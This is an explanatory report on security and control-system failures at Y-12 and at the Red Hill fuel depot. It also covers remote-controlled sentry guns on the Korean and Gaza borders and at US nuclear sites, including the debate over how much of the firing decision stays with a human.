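Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. The Department of Energy required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the plant, had set no repair time in its own policy. A senior contractor official first said critical repairs had to happen within five to ten days, then conceded that this was a goal, not a requirement. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, did class its cameras as critical, which suggests Y-12 could have done so.

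While equipment was broken, Y-12 relied on what the department calls compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded in an area without a working camera. This is reasonable for a few days, but it became permanent because it was often cheaper than a repair. It also made Y-12 more dependent on patrols, which were then cut. After the National Nuclear Security Administration told Y-12 in December 2011 to plan for less security money, the guard company, WSI Oak Ridge, dropped its nightly interior patrols and reduced its roving ones.

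Some federal officials at the site told the inspectors that they had not stepped in because they no longer had the authority. Under a new oversight system, the contractor largely assessed itself, and the officials believed they could not order a repair as long as the contractor had recorded the fault and arranged a compensatory measure. One said he had instructions not to evaluate how contractors did their work. Neile Miller, the agency's second-in-command, later told the House Committee on Armed Services in writing that site officials "lacked perspective" on how much the broken cameras weakened the whole system. Both explanations may be true. The officials had the information, but they did not analyse it and did not think they could act on it.

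B&W Y-12 received an "excellent" rating for its security work, which contributed to a $51 million incentive fee for the 2011 financial year. According to Sanchez, the contractor drafted that evaluation itself. An independent inspection in 2008 had found serious problems at Y-12. Glenn Podonsky, whose office carried out the inspection, testified that the site dealt with the problems in 2009 but let the improvements deteriorate over the next two years.

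Installing a new alarm and access-control system called Argus made Y-12's security problems worse. Y-12 was still installing it when the protesters broke in, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 15*. Managers had taken maintenance workers off repairs to do the installation, so the repair backlog grew. Argus was more sensitive than the old system, but Y-12 connected it to the old sensors and wiring. False and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25%.

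### Dismissals and repairs

The plant suspended nuclear operations until its staff had completed new security training. Six senior managers at the two companies retired or lost their posts, and five guards were fired, demoted or suspended without pay. The government reassigned two of its own senior security officials. It also ended WSI Oak Ridge's contract. B&W Y-12 took over the guard force in October 2012 and hired more than 550 of WSI's guards.

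At the September hearing, subcommittee chairman Michael Turner complained that, as far as he could tell, the only person fired was the officer who had reached the scene first. In *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, identified him as Kirk Garland, a guard with 30 years' experience at nuclear weapons sites, and argued that he was the one guard who had done his job. The inspectors' account of his conduct makes that hard to accept in full, but the decisions that left the camera broken and the failures to act on the alarms all came before he arrived.

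Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in, and officials told Congress that the cameras were working again within days. Podonsky said one of two failed cameras had only needed a tripped circuit breaker reset, but Friedman doubted that this was the whole problem. One repaired camera failed again within days.

By May 2013 the plant had, by its own account, replaced all the cameras on the inner fences, repaired the sensors, cleared the backlog of critical repairs and set a 24-hour standard for new ones (Huotari, 2013, *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion*). The guard force was slower to improve. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that inspectors who came to test the guards after the break-in found a copy of the next day's test in a guard official's patrol vehicle and had to rewrite the test. In June 2013 guards waved an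 unauthorised motorist through the main entrance.

### What later audits found

Poneman told Congress in written answers that independent reviews at other nuclear weapons sites had also found weak federal oversight and immature contractor self-assessment systems, though the problems were worst at Y-12. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was an earlier example. In 2008 both the laboratory and the federal officials on site gave its security a passing mark, but independent testers then gave it the lowest possible rating for guard force performance and protection of classified material.

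A Y-12 representative claimed a dramatic improvement in false and nuisance alarms in a guest column for Oak Ridge Today, *Y-12 wants to have best security in nation's nuclear weapons enterprise* (2013). The 2015 audit was less favourable. The figure of more than 35% is an average over 27 months, nearly all after the break-in, so it could hide some improvement. But alarm operators told the auditors that constant nuisance alarms still kept them from working efficiently.

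The DOE Office of Inspector General attributed much of the trouble to limited funding. The National Nuclear Security Administration had made only $80 million available for the upgrade, so Y-12 left out the new sensors and wiring cabinets. The part it completed cost more than $50 million, finished on time and on budget, and met every formal requirement, but the requirements did not include keeping the number of alarms workable.

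The Argus maps showed car parks and other clutter that slowed operators down, and the labels differed from those on the old system. Guards at Anniston had the opposite problem with a patrol robot's map, which showed too little. By October 2011, before the switch to Argus began, users had listed almost 200 problems with the system, 36 of them critical to its working. Managers put off fixing these until Argus was running, and asked security officials not to raise them at daily project meetings. Nearly half of the significant problems were still unresolved when the auditors did their review.

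Y-12 estimated in a review that fixing everything would cost about $300 million, but the National Nuclear Security Administration told the auditors that the cost was unknown. The agency agreed to identify and repair or replace the parts causing the most false and nuisance alarms. Site officials planned to make up for the old equipment with extra staff until they had the money to replace it. These findings date from August 2015 and don't show how Y-12's alarms perform today.

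## The Red Hill fuel spills and the control systems of bases

On 6 May 2021 a pipeline broke at Red Hill, the US Navy's underground fuel depot in the hills above Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The depot's automated system recorded a loss of about 20,000 gallons of jet fuel. Officials decided that most of it was still in the pipes, but it had collected in a plastic drain line of the fire-fighting system. In November a vehicle hit that line, and fuel reached a well that supplied drinking water to homes and offices in and around the base. About 6,000 people had nausea, headaches, rashes and other symptoms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple errors poisoned Pearl Harbor water, U.S. Navy report says* (2022).

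### From sensor to control room

A facility-related control system monitors and runs the equipment of a building or base, such as pumps, boilers, generators and fire alarms. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems (FRCS)* (2023), a set of design rules, sorts the parts of these systems into levels. Level 0 consists of sensors, such as pressure gauges, and actuators, such as valve motors, that control the flow of fuel, water or electricity. At levels 1 and 2, controllers read the sensors and operate the equipment. A controller is a small computer that repeats one program, for example to start a pump whenever a tank is nearly full. Level 3 connects a building's controllers to the wider network, level 4 contains the servers and the operators' screens, and level 5 covers outside connections.

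The controllers differ from the servers and screens, which are much like office computers. A rule that locks the screen when a user walks away cannot apply to a device without a screen, and a simple sensor cannot log who used it. The Department of Defense cites a fire alarm panel that cannot read staff identity cards. A manufacturer could build a version that does, but it would need new safety certification and would probably be less reliable than the standard one. Controllers also stay in service longer. HPAC Engineering's *Cybersecurity*, a trade article, gives 10 to 20 years for these systems and three to seven for ordinary computer equipment.

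Secrecy is usually the top priority in office systems. In a control system, it matters more that the equipment keeps running and that its readings and commands are correct, because a wrong command can burst a pipe.

### The pressure surge of May 2021

The fullest account of the Red Hill spills is the U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the 6 May 2021 and 20 November 2021 Incidents* (2022), which combines the work of two rear admirals. The depot moved fuel between its tanks and the harbour through pipelines in a tunnel. An operator in the control room followed a written sequence of steps for operating the valves and pumps, and a worker called a rover walked the tunnel.

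On 6 May the operators transferred jet fuel incorrectly. They left open the valves between the storage tanks and a surge tank and relied on a closed butterfly valve to hold the fuel back. The *Red Hill JP5 Pipe Mitigation Report* explains that butterfly valves can throttle a flow but leak when the pressure on one side is much higher. Fuel drained away and left a vacuum in the pipeline. When the operator opened Tank 12, fuel rushed into the empty space until it hit the fuel beyond and stopped abruptly.

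A standard formula gives the size of such a surge:

pressure rise = density of the fuel × speed of the pressure wave × change in the fuel's speed

If fuel with a density of 800 kg per cubic metre is moving at 3 metres a second and stops suddenly, a pressure wave travelling at 1,000 metres a second raises the pressure by 2.4 million pascals, or about 350 pounds per square inch. These are round numbers, not measurements from Red Hill, but they show how fuel moving at a jogging pace can wreck a steel pipeline. The surge at Red Hill shifted the pipe and broke two couplings, near Tanks 18 and 20.

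The rover heard a loud noise and told the control room. At 18:12 the operator began closing off Tank 12. He checked that the level in Tank 20 was steady and correctly concluded that the leak was in the pipeline, not the tank. But Tank 12's valves had stayed open for about two minutes after the surge, and the weight of the fuel in the tank pushed more fuel out through the broken couplings.

The Automated Fuel Handling Equipment, the system that tracked the depot's fuel, recorded a drop of 19,866 gallons in Tank 12 over 50 seconds, starting at 18:13. The loss probably began earlier than recorded, because the gauge had limited precision and the system read it only at intervals.

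The control room had received little useful warning. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Redacted Navy Red Hill log shows critical system warnings* (2022), the system had been raising alarms constantly since about 7 a.m., when workers began moving fuel. It's unclear how many of these pointed to the coming failure, but so many alarms could have numbed the operators, as they did the guards at Y-12. A U.S. Navy press release later acknowledged that the alarm meant to flag a mismatch between fuel leaving and fuel arriving had a set point too high to catch the problem.

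### The missing 20,000 gallons

Most of the spilled fuel ran into a sump, a pit in the tunnel floor that collected used fire-fighting foam. Four pumps there, each able to move 1,000 gallons a minute, started automatically. They could have emptied 19,377 gallons into the foam drain line in less than five minutes. A low stretch of the line could hold 30,000 to 40,000 gallons, so the fuel stayed there and never reached the collection tank at the far end.

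A technician checked the pump controllers that evening and saw no lights and heard no sound. The collection tank was empty. He concluded that the pumps had not run, even though the sump was full to the grate, a level that should have started them. A contractor then checked a panel that was supposed to record the pumps' activity and found none recorded. Contractors worked out only after the November spill that the pump controller had not been communicating properly with that panel. The rover had heard a pump, but he had never heard the fire system's pumps before and mistook it for a different pump. The tunnel's cameras were no help because the Navy had mishandled their replacement.

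The staff therefore estimated the spill without counting the fuel that the pumps had removed. The deputy fuels director judged by eye that the tunnel held 1,000 to 1,500 gallons. Engineers calculated that the pipe above the broken coupling would hold 1,016 gallons, then raised the figure to 1,618 when they found the second broken coupling behind a partition.

The day after the spill, the accounting staff had found a loss of 20,139 gallons. The engineers' figure left 18,521 gallons, or 92% of the loss, unexplained. The fuel department decided that this fuel had gone back into the pipeline, a theory that became known as "packed in the pipe".

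The theory could not explain a net loss, because the accounts are calculated as if every pipeline were always full. If a pipe had earlier lost 20,000 gallons to a tank, that tank's level would have risen and the accounts would have shown a gain. Refilling the pipe would only have cancelled that gain. According to the U.S. Navy investigators, a net loss could come only from a recorded transfer out of the system, a faulty tank gauge or a leak.

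Several people came close to finding the error. The officer who led the first Navy inquiry knew about the 20,000 gallons but left them out of his report because he did not think them relevant. An engineering firm listed the drop in Tank 12 in a timeline, but none of the technical staff who reviewed its report asked about the drop. The head of the Navy's engineering command in Hawaii suspected the estimate was too low because it ignored the pressure in the pipe. His chief engineer checked the calculations in June and accepted them after colleagues told him the system had not been under pressure. The fuel system's records would have shown him that Tank 12's valves were open. The head of the command raised his doubts again in October but took the matter no further after the depot's commander repeated the pipe theory.

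On 29 September, contractors heard a similar noise when an operator opened a valve at Tank 4. According to *October 3 2021 238 pm email from CAPT Hornyak to RADM Stamatopoulos* (Hornyak, 2022), staff then retrieved a week of pressure records to see whether earlier transfers had contributed. The depot's operators and engineers first learned the cause of the May accident from a single training slide after this second surge.

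On 1 October the Navy told Hawaii's health department that 1,618 gallons of fuel had spilled, one-thirteenth of the actual amount, and that it had recovered all but 38 gallons.

Automation bias does not explain this mistake well. The staff trusted the silent panel, which was wrong, but explained away the correct reading on the tank gauge. They had also formed an estimate before the accounts were ready, and each later check used the same assumption about the pipe.

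### The November release and the drinking water

On 20 November a worker driving a small train through the tunnel struck a drain valve on the foam line and cracked the plastic pipe. Fuel poured out about 380 feet from the entrance to the Red Hill well's pumping station. A rover soon reported a smell of fuel, but the first reports to senior officers described a water leak from a fire main. The depot's commander and the head of the engineering command passed that account to the Navy's regional headquarters. By about 21:45 the depot's commander knew the liquid was fuel, but the region's spill coordinator still believed it was water when investigators interviewed him on 16 December.

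The tunnel's drainage system made the spill worse. A pump in the groundwater sump was set to run automatically, and it discharged into an underground tank that overflowed into the soil. The deputy fuels director told investigators that staff had switched it off before he arrived at about 17:45. The technician who switched off the pumps said that he had seen them running, and he gave a time more than four hours later. The Navy did not discover where the sump emptied until 9 December.

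It took about 21 hours to rig a catchment under the leak and about 34 to cap the pipe. Nobody closed the well during that time. A utility worker looked inside the door of its pump room on the first evening, saw no fuel and left. A resident reported a chemical smell in tap water on 27 November, and 37 more calls came in the next day. The regional commander had the well shut down that evening, eight days after the spill.

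On 29 November the base commander told residents there was no immediate sign that the water was unsafe and that he and his staff were drinking it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Failure Points* (2024) reports that investigators found he did not know the well was inside the fuel facility, and did not understand how close the spill was to it until 5 December. Hawaii's health department announced on 19 March 2022 that every home had safe water again.

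The U.S. Navy's final volumes, which it updated in April 2022, account for the fuel as follows.

| Fuel | Gallons |
|---|---|
| Spilled on 6 May 2021 | 20,957 |
| Recovered soon after that spill | 1,580 |
| Most that could have entered the foam line | 19,377 |
| Recovered soon after the November spill | 12,311 |
| Drained from the foam line later | 989 |
| Recovered elsewhere, including 152 from the well | 535 |
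| Never recovered | 5,542 |

Some or all of the 5,542 gallons contaminated the well and the water system. The investigators' January 2022 report had put the unrecovered fuel at 3,322 gallons, but engineers then measured the pipeline as installed and found that more had spilled.

### Procedure, design and command

The Navy's first inquiry blamed operator error for the May accident and recommended only more training in following the written orders. The operators did make the error, but the system also had a design problem, because one wrong valve sequence could destroy a pipeline. The mitigation report proposed low-pressure alarms and more pressure sensors, which could have revealed the vacuum before anyone opened Tank 12.

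The foam line's plastic pipe was also a design fault, because military rules required steel. The Navy discovered the substitution before it accepted the system, but kept most of the plastic because replacing it would cost too much. Officials knew the line would be usable only once if it ever carried fuel. Navy investigators thought a steel pipe would probably not have sagged into the train's path, or broken if the train had hit it.

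Three senior commands disagreed about who was responsible for the foam system, so nobody maintained it for two years after the Navy accepted its drainage part in 2019. As a result, the system fell into disrepair, and staff who had never worked on the drainage line did not know that it could hold fuel or that somebody had to drain its low points by hand. Repairs at Y-12 also waited while responsibility was unclear.

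Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2022) reported that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, warned that other sites might have problems similar to Red Hill's. The Pentagon's inspector general later recommended assessing leak detection at other Navy fuel sites, according to ABC News. In March 2022 the Secretary of Defense decided to empty and close Red Hill.

### Rules for protecting control systems

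Hacking did not cause the Red Hill fuel spills, but most of the Pentagon's rules for control systems concern deliberate interference. Although these rules apply to almost every networked control system that the military builds or renovates, they would not have corrected the mistaken belief that 18,521 gallons of fuel were in a pipe.

Each system is first rated low, moderate or high, according to how badly its failure would affect a military mission. The rating determines a list of protections, which the designer adapts to the equipment. An authorising official then weighs the remaining risk and grants or refuses an authority to operate, and nobody may run the system without one. The Department of Defense stresses that following its design rules does not guarantee this approval. Because the rating is based on missions, a drain line for fire-fighting foam could also be rated very low, although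 fuel from such a line made thousands of people ill.

The design rules set sensible limits on what anyone can do over a network. For example, the thermostat in a server room that must stay at 65 degrees Fahrenheit all year should not be remotely adjustable. Each subsystem should keep working when another fails, and designers should not provide remote access. One practical obstacle, according to the rules, is that a project may reach the design stage before anyone has identified the system's owner. Red Hill's foam system still had no identified owner years after construction.

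It is unclear whether the 2023 edition is still in force. One government copy of the Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-06* (2023) is stamped "cancelled", but the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Design and Construction of Control Systems* (2026) still cited that edition in February 2026.

In November 2025 the Pentagon's chief information officer added guidance on applying "zero trust" to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Under zero trust, a network checks every request for access, even from users and devices already inside it. This would make it harder for an intruder to move from one building's systems to the next. But zero trust is difficult to apply to a 15-year-old controller that cannot check anyone's identity. For such devices, the design rules already suggest substitutes, such as locked cabinets.

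A base must also know which devices it has. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2015 that none of the military services had a complete inventory of the control systems on its installations. The services also told the auditors that they struggled to find people who understood both control systems and cybersecurity. The report is more than a decade old, so it doesn't show how complete the inventories are today.

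### Warnings about Volt Typhoon

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and their partners warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government. They reported that it had entered the computer networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In some cases it had kept access for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to move from office networks to control systems so that it could disrupt services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

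The warning was about access and preparation, not an attack that had cut off a base. It matters to bases because many buy power and water from civilian utilities and can lose that supply even if every controller on the base is protected.

### Running a base by hand

If a control system fails or nobody can trust it, staff can in principle start pumps and set valves by hand. The Department of Defense encourages designers to consider this. Manual controls, local display panels and trained staff on site can justify a lower rating for a system, which reduces its security requirements. The base then relies on manual operation in place of some security protections, so if staff cannot actually run the system by hand, it has neither the fallback nor the protections it replaced.

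Manual work takes many people. Suppose a base has 20 important buildings, and someone must spend 15 minutes in each every hour. That takes five people at a time, not counting travel. Covering one post around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for leave, so the base would need 25. Red Hill's fuel department had no spare staff of this kind. U.S. Navy investigators found that its parent command had not formally reviewed the department's staffing in ten years. On the night of the November spill, the department's workers exceeded their permitted hours, and another command had to supply drivers for the vacuum trucks.

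The people also need practice and accurate drawings. A rover at Red Hill searched for a valve to stop the leak but could not find one. He later closed a valve on another part of the fire system, but this had no effect. No one discovered a drain beneath the tunnel floor for two weeks. The investigators found no evidence that the base or the region had ever held a drill for a spill there. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that in 2022 other investigators saw maintenance workers at Pearl Harbor's fuel facilities tell the fuels director that they had no maintenance training and that their work orders were too vague to complete.

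Even a well-trained crew can take over only processes that change slowly. A building may take hours to overheat, but the surge at Red Hill broke the pipeline before anyone could react. Preventing it would have required an automatic safeguard, such as an interlock that keeps a tank valve shut while the pipe beyond it is under vacuum.

A few bases have tested how they would cope without power by cutting off their own supply. In April 2019 Fort Bragg, an Army base in North Carolina, did so for about half a day without warning its residents. The base said it wanted to see realistic reactions and find weaknesses. Its announcement did not include how the backup equipment had performed, so it shows only that such a test is possible.

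The case for such tests is strong, because small failure rates add up. If a base has 50 backup generators and each starts 95% of the time, an average of two or three will fail per outage, and the chance that all 50 start is only about 8%. Testing each generator alone can also miss a faulty connection between the generator and the building. The Department of Defense's design rules require a generator to start when it detects the loss of mains power, without waiting for a network command. Cutting the power is the most direct way to check this.

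A half-day test is too short to show whether fuel deliveries and tired crews can keep the generators running for a week. A power cut is also easier to notice than most failures. At Red Hill the pumps, gauges and screens all had power, and the staff did not switch to emergency procedures because they did not believe any fuel was missing.

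## Remote-controlled guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

A remote weapon station has much the same sensors, links and screens as a fuel depot's control system, but it controls a gun. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, found only three models of sentry gun that detect and track people automatically: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II and Israel's Sentry-Tech. All three recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and a person at a console has to make that distinction.

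### South Korea's SGR-A1

South Korea unveiled the SGR-A1 gun in September 2006. A team of companies led by Samsung Techwin had developed it to help guard the border with North Korea, which runs through the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a buffer strip about four kilometres wide. Farivar (2006) reported in *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* that the government was expected to buy 1,000 of the guns at $200,000 each for the border, the coast and military airfields.

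*SGR series*, a brochure from the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, describes a low-light camera and a thermal camera that search the area. A second low-light camera, with a laser rangefinder, follows a target that either the software or the operator has picked. Kumagai (2007) reports in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* that pattern-recognition software distinguishes people from animals and other objects.

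Velez-Green (2015) reports in *The South Korean Sentry* that the gun can spot a target about two miles away by day and one mile away at night. Its Daewoo K3 light machine gun reaches only 800 metres. If someone walked towards the gun over open ground at 1.5 metres a second, an operator could watch them for about 27 minutes by day, or 9 at night, before they came within range. Hills and trees would cut that time sharply.

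The SGR-A1 treats anyone entering the DMZ as an enemy, then tries to identify the person by voice recognition and an access code, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*. If the person cannot give the code at ten metres, the system can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or fire its machine gun, according to DMZ War's *DMZ Tech & Robots*, a less reliable source. The code protects a returning South Korean patrol, but a North Korean defector would not know it. SIPRI reports that the gun can recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, which would help some defectors.

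Little has been documented about its deployment. *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), an article on the military news site StrategyPage, says that South Korea halted plans to replace some border guards with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test ended in 2007, because the sensors failed to detect people crossing. No official account seems to confirm this.

The best-documented trial began in 2010. A defence ministry spokesman confirmed in July that the military was testing sentry robots along the border, according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010). The South Korean news agency Yonhap reported that one unit, costing about $330,000, had gone to a guard post in the central section of the DMZ in June. But SIPRI says the army never fielded the gun inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. The ministry's description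 of tests along the border would fit a position just outside the DMZ's southern boundary.

Later accounts also conflict. According to SecurityInformed, Samsung Techwin claimed the SGR-A1 had been successfully deployed along the DMZ, and Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational. In 2017 SIPRI listed the gun as retired after experimental use in Iraq and Afghanistan. The evidence suggests the gun was tested on the border, but not that 1,000 were purchased.

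### Could the SGR-A1 fire without approval?

Samsung Techwin has repeatedly denied that its robots can fire on their own. The company told Popular Science in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". In 2013 the company still said that a human in a remote bunker must make the decision to fire, according to TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*.

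South Korea's defense ministry spokesman declined to give details in 2010, but Army Technology, following Yonhap, described an operator ordering the robot to fire its machine gun or a 40 mm grenade launcher. SIPRI reports that the gun could only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each gun needed at least an operator and a commander. Even Human Rights Watch (2012), which opposes autonomous weapons, said that the gun fires if a human gives the command, though it called the gun a "precursor" to such weapons.

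Velez-Green sets out the contrary evidence. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said that the ultimate decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make the decision. The word "should" is weak support for that, since an engineer might also use it to explain why the gun has a key. Velez-Green also cites a university report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations, all of which describe an autonomous function. Some of these sources may have relied on the same early reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

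Velez-Green adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to such a function because of the bad press about killer robots. If so, their denials are weak evidence against the function, but they don't show that it existed. The more detailed descriptions of the gun in use have a human in the loop, but it is unresolved whether Samsung also built a mode without one.

The answer would determine whether the gun counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous under US policy. The engineering difference is small, because the gun already finds and follows people by itself and its trigger is electrically controlled. Someone would have to rewire the gun to bypass Samsung's key if the key physically closes the firing circuit, but an update could remove the lock if it is only software. TribLive reports that experts thought an operator could hack the robot so that it makes its own decisions.

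The Super aEgis II, from the South Korean company DODAAM, shows how easily the human role can change. According to SIPRI, DODAAM designed it to detect, question, warn and shoot people by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then fire it manually. In the other two modes, the gun can fire by itself, with or without human supervision. It reportedly protects air bases in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. DODAAM says all its customers use the mode that requires approval, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

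Velez-Green argues that South Korea would be safer with a human on the loop. Waves of attackers, or simultaneous crossings at several points, could overwhelm operators who must approve every shot, and a stronger defence would make North Korea less likely to attack. He thinks the risk to civilians is low because there are none in the DMZ and most refugees go round it through China, but those who cross it directly would still be at risk. He concedes that a supervisor would probably be too late to prevent the first wrongful shooting and could only stop further ones.

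### Sentry-Tech on the Gaza fence

Israel's army adopted Sentry-Tech, made by the Israeli arms company Rafael, for its border with Gaza. Palestinian fighters had often attacked the patrols guarding the fence, according to StrategyPage's *Iron Man Is Jewish* (2008), so unmanned towers would keep soldiers out of reach. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes towers along the fence with 7.62 mm machine guns that observers activate from a command centre.

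When a sensor detects someone near the fence, the system alerts an operator, who takes control of the station and examines the person on video. SIPRI says the operator can warn the person over the station's audio equipment and watch how they react. If the person keeps coming, the operator decides whether to fire, within the limits set by the army's orders and commanders, and does any aiming and firing.

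By 2021 these guns were part of a much larger barrier. It cost $1.1 billion and had radar, cameras and underground sensors, and Israelis hailed it as an "iron wall", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*.

### The failure of 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters attacked along the whole Gaza border. They disabled towers and communications, using cheap drones to knock out some of the barrier's equipment, and broke through the fence in many places.

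Ynetnews' *37 soldiers didn’t stop 3 terrorists from killing 17 civilians* describes the army's inquiry into the fighting at Netiv HaAsara, a village a few hundred metres from Gaza. The inquiry found that the operator of the army's remote guns, called See-Shoot, stopped at least ten attackers who were trying to storm the village. But the sector had four remote heavy machine guns and only one working control station, so the operator could fire only one gun at a time.

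The guns also could not stop three attackers who flew over the barrier on powered paragliders and killed 17 civilians in the village. A larger force on foot left after a technical error kept it from breaching the village wall, so the defenders were lucky to face only three attackers inside.

The inquiry criticised the army for relying too much on barriers and technology. About 40 soldiers protected Netiv HaAsara until 2021, when the army cut them to a small squad. On 7 October that squad had four soldiers, and their radio batteries soon ran out. By 6:55 a.m. 37 soldiers were facing the three attackers, but even with that many, the soldiers failed to coordinate and hesitated to advance. The village's own security coordinator told its 25 trained volunteers to stay indoors.

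Nahal Oz, an army base half a mile from Gaza, housed surveillance soldiers and a command centre. When Hamas attacked on a Saturday, only one soldier was guarding the perimeter fence, according to JNS's *Internal IDF probe*. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that the watchtowers were empty, with their machine guns locked in storage, and that the army routinely cut the base's combat force by about half at weekends. Hamas knew this routine and the location of every room, including the command centre.

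The first 65 attackers raided the Nahal Oz base at 6:30 a.m., according to Israel National News. They later kidnapped seven observers, and at noon they set fire to a building with 22 soldiers inside, 15 of whom died. In all, 53 soldiers were killed at the base, according to *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate* (Shoval, 2025).

The army investigated itself, and its findings have gaps. Ynetnews' *‘Can you guarantee it won't happen again?’* reports that police and the Shin Bet security service did not cooperate with the army's inquiries, and that many lead investigators were also commanding troops in combat. The published account of Netiv HaAsara does not explain why only one control station was working.

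Even so, the two cases show that central control can let one failure disable every gun. Suppose four guns each have their own crew, and each crew has a 10% chance of being out of action. If those failures are independent, all four guns are out of action in 1 case in 10,000. If the four instead depend on one control room with a 1% chance of failure, they are all out of action in at least 1 case in 100. An attacker can raise that risk by targeting the control room first.

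A second control station in another place would help, but it would need its own links and trained operators. Guards nearby are a better reserve if they have working radios, weapons at hand and orders to act when the guns stop. Armies often buy remote guns partly to save money on guards, so they can easily cut the guards they would need if the guns stopped working.

### Remote guns at US nuclear sites

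The United States uses similar guns at some nuclear weapons sites. The first in the weapons complex went to Y-12, the Tennessee plant that protesters later broke into, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites*. Sandia, a government laboratory, adapted a design by the company Precision Remotes. Electric actuators aim an automatic or semi-automatic rifle, and it takes two people in a control room to operate it. The guns can be up to a mile from the operators, according to American City & County's *Remote Weapons System Deployed At Oak Ridge Nuclear Plant*.

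*NTS Security Upgrades* lists towers with remote-controlled guns among the equipment chosen for the Nevada site where MDARS robots patrolled. Some of it was still on order. The National Nuclear Security Administration also described armoured vehicles there with remotely operated .50 calibre weapons. These documents are well over a decade old, and the number of guns in service today is not public.

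Much more is known about how the guns should work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008) states that such a weapon must fire only on a human operator's command. The operator must give three separate commands. The first enables the weapon, the second releases its safeties and loads it if necessary, and the third fires it. At least one command must travel over its own hard-wired circuit, which cuts power close to the trigger.

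The standard puts the chance of all three commands failing at once below one in a million. This would follow if, for example, each had a 1% chance of occurring by mistake and the three were independent:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

The hard-wired circuit matters because a single software fault could otherwise send all three commands.

Other rules limit how the gun moves and fires. Physical stops can keep it from turning towards an occupied building, for example, and staff can program no-fire zones. A sensor may automatically swing the gun towards an alarm, but the safeties must stay on as it moves. Each operator may fire at only one target at a time. If power or communication fails, the weapon must go into a safe state and stay there even when the connection returns.

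The standard is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding. In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Energy posted a notice on RevCom, its system for reviewing standards, that it planned to revise the standard to reflect newer technology. The department does not appear to have published the revised version.

### Does distance improve the decision?

These rules make it very unlikely that a gun will fire without a human command, but they cannot ensure that the human has understood the situation. Supporters of remote guns claim that distance also helps operators understand it, because an operator who is not in danger can wait before firing. Steve Scott, a manager at Sandia, said that removing some of the stress "leads to better decisions".

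The argument is plausible, because a guard facing an armed man at 20 metres may shoot out of fear, while an operator in a control room can give another warning and ask a colleague to look. According to SIPRI, stress helped lead the crew of the US warship Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was a fighter diving to attack them. People who had not feared for their lives might have read the display more carefully.

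Sandia's published results do not test this claim, however. Trained operators practised against mock attackers, and computer simulations often showed longer delays for the attackers and more accurate fire against them, but neither measure shows whether operators are better at recognising someone they should not shoot. An experiment could mix armed attackers with lost workers and protesters, then compare the mistakes of remote operators with those of guards on site.

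Being out of danger may also make operators more willing to use force. In the West Bank, Israel installed remote-controlled turrets that fire tear gas, among other things. In the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), residents of the Al Arub refugee camp said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. Their testimony does not show whether soldiers on foot would have used less gas.

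Recorded video and logs are a clearer advantage. The U.S. Department of Energy recommends automatically recording the operator's actions, with the time, each command and the state of the weapon. Combined with video, this record would let investigators see much of what the operator saw, which is rarely possible after a guard fires a rifle. The record helps only after a shooting, and only if someone outside the unit can examine it.

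The operator also sees less than a guard on the spot would. A zoomed-in camera with a three-degree field of view covers a strip only about 42 metres wide at 800 metres, so a child 30 metres from the target would be out of the picture. A second, wider camera helps if the operator has time to look at it. Delay on the link adds another error, because with a lag of half a second, someone running at five metres a second is 2.5 metres from where the screen shows them. The Department of Energy therefore wants systems to cancel commands that arrive too late to be safe.

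Time pressure depends mostly on the number of targets. If one person is walking towards a fence, the operator may have several minutes to think. At Netiv HaAsara, one operator had to choose between four guns during an assault. A mass attack makes it more likely that the people on screen are fighters, but leaves the operator less time to notice someone who is not.

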